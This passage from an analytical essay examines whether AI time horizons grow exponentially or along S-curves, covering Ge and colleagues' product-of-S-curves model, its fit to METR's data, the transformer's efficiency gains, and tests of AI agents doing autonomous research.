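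| New methods | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| One a year, each worth 8-fold | 8-fold a year |
| One every two years, each worth 8-fold | 2.8-fold a year on average |
| One a year, each worth 4-fold | 4-fold a year |
| None after the latest one's midpoint | 2.8-fold in the first year, 4% in the second |

If the successors stop, growth nearly stops within two years, however long the exponential lasted before that.

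Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose a model of this kind, in which capability is a product of S-curves. In its simplest form,

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $x$ is time, $k$ is the number of component technologies and $\alpha$ is the gap between their inflection points. At its inflection point, a component has reached half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so three components that each grow at a rate of 1 give a total of 3. If a unit of time is a year and the inflection points are far apart, the phases look like this:

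| Components still growing | Growth rate | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 20-fold | 2.8 months |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4-fold | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7-fold | 8.3 months |
| 0 | 0 | None | – |

All the components grow from the beginning in this version, so the total growth rate can only fall. That doesn't match METR's data, in which doubling times have become shorter. The version that Ge and colleagues fit to the data avoids the problem by letting reasoning arrive late:

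$$h = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr)$$

The time horizon $h$ depends on a base component $b$, which covers pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, and a reasoning component $r$, which is zero for models without reasoning. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set how much each component contributes. Growth in $h$ can therefore speed up when reasoning appears, and $h$ levels off once both components do.

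### The fit to METR's data

Ge and colleagues used METR's results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They compared several curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between a curve and the measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
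| One S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The S-curves fit best, but the comparison favours them. It scores each curve by its squared error in minutes, and only the single S-curve was fitted to minimise that error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a 50% error as equally bad for a weak model and a strong one. When errors are squared in minutes, the score depends almost entirely on the strong models. A 10% error on a model with a horizon of 160 minutes adds 256 to the sum of squares, while predicting 20 seconds for a model with a horizon of 2 seconds adds 0.09. The two-part model also has more adjustable numbers than the exponential, and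 all the curves were scored on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say the comparison isn't rigorous.

The single S-curve reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2025. In the two-part model, the base component reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. The two-part forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

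These dates also imply rough heights for the plateau. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The single curve reached that point two months before GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling is at most about four and a half hours, or seven on METR's revised tasks. In the two-part model, the horizon can roughly double after June 2026 if the base component has nearly levelled off by then. Doubling GPT-5's horizon every seven months gives between 6 and 11 hours in early July, depending on the set of tasks, which puts the plateau at very roughly 12 to 20 hours.

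### What newer models did to the forecast

Evidence against the single S-curve came the same month the paper appeared, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, though METR's corrections could lower that to between 5 and 9.

The two-part forecast lasted longer. METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon is at least twice the implied plateau. The figure is rough because human times for the longest tasks are only estimates, but it does not suggest that growth flattened in July.

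Some forecasters who expected exponential growth were also too cautious. Cotra's January forecast for the end of 2026 had a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

The failed forecast doesn't refute the idea behind the model. Ge and colleagues said that progress would plateau unless another breakthrough arrived, and long-running agents may have been one. Reasoning may also have had more room to improve than the early data suggested. Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible too, although the ICML conference version has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

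The base component has been less predictable than it is in the model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a break from trend in OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In November, METR had discussed a recent acceleration in pretraining loss. If pretraining sped up again two years after its supposed inflection point, a method can resume faster progress after levelling off. The ECI shows no matching break, and METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better results.

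Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend in real work is much weaker than benchmarks suggest. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the ECI and METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. The gap is a good reason not to treat a 40-hour horizon as a week of ordinary work. The slower growth is weaker evidence of levelling off, because it covers only four months at one company, and employees may give better models harder tasks.

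### Why the ceiling stays hidden

An S-curve with ceiling $L$ relates to the exponential $E$ that it starts out on by

$$h = E\left(1 - \frac{h}{L}\right)$$

At a tenth of the ceiling, the horizon is therefore only 10% below the exponential.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 25% | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |

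The upper end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate. With errors that large, a single model's result wouldn't fall clearly below the exponential until the curve was about halfway to its ceiling, with only one doubling left. Results from several models together would show the slowdown somewhat earlier. Before that, doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling later gives almost the same curve, so the data fit both about equally well.

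The same ambiguity affects forecasts of acceleration. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates when time horizons will reach 125 years. The 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 if growth is steady, and from July 2028 to March 2032 if it accelerates.

The way progress is measured can also change the shape of its curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As models pass through the easier range, their progress will appear to surge and then slow down, even if their underlying ability improves steadily.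 Since time horizons have grown faster after passing 30 minutes, this correction makes recent progress look more impressive.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

The best-studied case of one method replacing another is the shift from recurrent networks to the transformer, today's architecture. Before 2017, many language models were recurrent networks, often of a type called the LSTM. An LSTM processes one token at a time and keeps information from earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can access every earlier token directly and process all the tokens of a training text in parallel.

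Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. Extrapolating to a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a 352-fold advantage.

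Another large gain came from balancing model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. For 100 times the compute, their formula calls for a model about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in equal proportion, so the model and the data would each be 10 times as large. Gundlach and colleagues credit this correction with a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale.

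| Source of efficiency, up to 2023 | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. They cover only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. An earlier study by Ho and others estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of 6.5 for better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions. If none of that factor came from the transformer, its share would fall to 59%. The transformer's true advantage could also be smaller, because the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude and few people have tuned large LSTMs carefully.

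Algorithmic efficiency can rise steadily without a steady supply of new methods, as long as compute keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The whole trend comes from larger training runs that get more out of the transformer, which is an old invention.

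Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also weaken the assumption that gains from separate technologies multiply. Several improvements would have given a 21.7-fold gain if their individual gains had multiplied, but together they gave a 7.9-fold gain. These improvements were parts of one network, so the finding may not apply to pretraining and reasoning. However, Ge and colleagues' model depends on the assumption that gains multiply, and they didn't test it.

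### Reasoning models and long-running agents

By available estimates, the move from larger pretraining runs to reasoning brought a smaller gain than the move to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from reasoning was equivalent to using 10 times the pretraining compute. Reasoning models still rely on transformers and pretraining, so reasoning has mostly added a new source of gains to the old ones.

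There have been three large steps since 2017 (transformers, better balance and reasoning), or about one every three years. If such steps arrived at random at that rate, there would be a 37% chance of none in any given three years. If only transformers and reasoning count, the chance is about 51%. A long gap would be unsurprising, although automated researchers could make steps more frequent.

Long-running agents are the newest source of gains. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the AI company Prime Intellect measured how much the extra time helps. Across 153 runs without internet access, 18 models tried to train a small GPT to a set loss in as few steps as possible. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

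| Model | Gap to the human record closed after one day | Gap closed in the whole run | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 gained as much in the following week as it had on the first day. Its returns clearly diminished, but it could still use the extra time to improve. Prime Intellect mostly extended the runs that looked promising, so the table overstates how well longer runs do.

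### New designs in 2025 and 2026

Developers who publish their designs have mostly changed parts of the transformer without replacing it. The most widespread change is mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which R1 is built, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. Based on other studies, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this technique cuts training compute by about half.

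Other changes target attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation for attention. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary, much as an LSTM does, so the computation only doubles. Hybrid models use both kinds. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, has three linear layers for every ordinary one. Moonshot found that it generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context, but the gain in training efficiency was only about 1.16-fold. Faster output still matters because reasoning models and agents can get better results by generating more text.

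The Chinese company MiniMax tried a hybrid, then went back to ordinary attention for its M2 model that same month. The hybrid had looked competitive in small tests, but at larger scale it was worse at multi-step reasoning.

A more radical change lets the network do more computation without writing out intermediate steps. Huginn, a 2025 research model with 3.5 billion weights, runs the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token. This removes the fixed limit on consecutive steps per token. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more repetitions, up to about the amount of computation a 50-billion-weight model uses, but it remained far behind the best models of the time.

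None of these measured gains is close to the transformer's. The comparison is a little unfair, because the transformer's 352-fold gain is for very large training runs, and its advantage was much smaller at the scale where researchers first tested it. A larger improvement could also be in use already, since the leading American companies publish so little.

### Whether AI can find the next architecture

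AI systems have found small architectural improvements. In July 2025, a Chinese research group reported that its automated system, ASI-Arch, had run 1,773 experiments and found 106 linear-attention designs that beat earlier ones. But it tested them only on small models, so they may not be useful in large ones.

Prime Intellect's agents found nothing fundamentally new, and their winning ingredients all resembled published methods. The task rewarded better optimizers, the procedures that adjust the weights, so the results provide little evidence about architecture. People made a deeper discovery in a similar competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, which produced Muon, an optimizer later used in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The four speedrun records that credited AI agents by April 2026 came from narrower changes, including faster kernels and a better training schedule.

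The strongest agents in Prime Intellect's tests had mostly the same ideas as the weaker ones but ran better experiments. They repeated tests that gave borderline results and returned to rejected ideas after the training recipe changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. These habits would be useful for finding new architectures, where one component often depends on another.

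Researchers can check a faster kernel in minutes by confirming that it gives the same answers in less time. A new architecture gives different answers, so they have to train it and compare the results, which vary by chance from run to run. Prime Intellect accepted a record only after eight training runs. Researchers also have to choose new settings for each model size, because a poor learning rate can make a good design look bad.

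Scale makes the problem much harder. Suppose a new architecture has 0.8 times the efficiency of the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, and its relative efficiency rises by 58% with every hundredfold increase in compute:

| Training compute | Efficiency compared with the old architecture |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.8 times |
| 10²⁰ | 1.3 |
| 10²² | 2.0 |
| 10²⁴ | 3.2 |
| 10²⁶ | 5.0 |

Researchers who tested this design at 10¹⁸ operations would reject it. A test at 10²⁰ would show a modest gain but use 100 times as much compute. AI could help by predicting large-scale results from a series of small tests, but it would have to detect the improving trend in a design that still looks worse.

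### Signs that successors are running out

Tracking each source of gains separately would be more informative than starting with the total, where an S-curve shows up late. For pretraining, developers could compare every new recipe with a recent one, such as the best from two years earlier, at several model sizes. If the advantage shrank towards zero while research effort grew, good new methods would be getting scarce, even if efficiency measured against GPT-2 kept rising.

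The corresponding test for agents is how much successive models gain from more time. If new models did better than older ones on the first day but no longer gained more than them from the following week, longer runs would be levelling off as a source of progress. Companies could test reasoning in the same way by varying the number of tokens.

The time spent on failed ideas is another early sign. The Decoder reports that leading NanoGPT contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If the hours needed for each 1% gain rose steeply for both people and agents, and better agents didn't reduce them, the remaining ideas would probably be harder to find, not just beyond one model's ability.

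The case that too few new methods are replacing the old ones would be most convincing if pretraining, reasoning and agents all slowed at the same time, and if large-scale tests of many candidates over several years found no new method that helped as much as a tenfold increase in compute. Forecasters could help by publishing their fitted curves in advance, as Ge and colleagues did, and scoring them against models released later.
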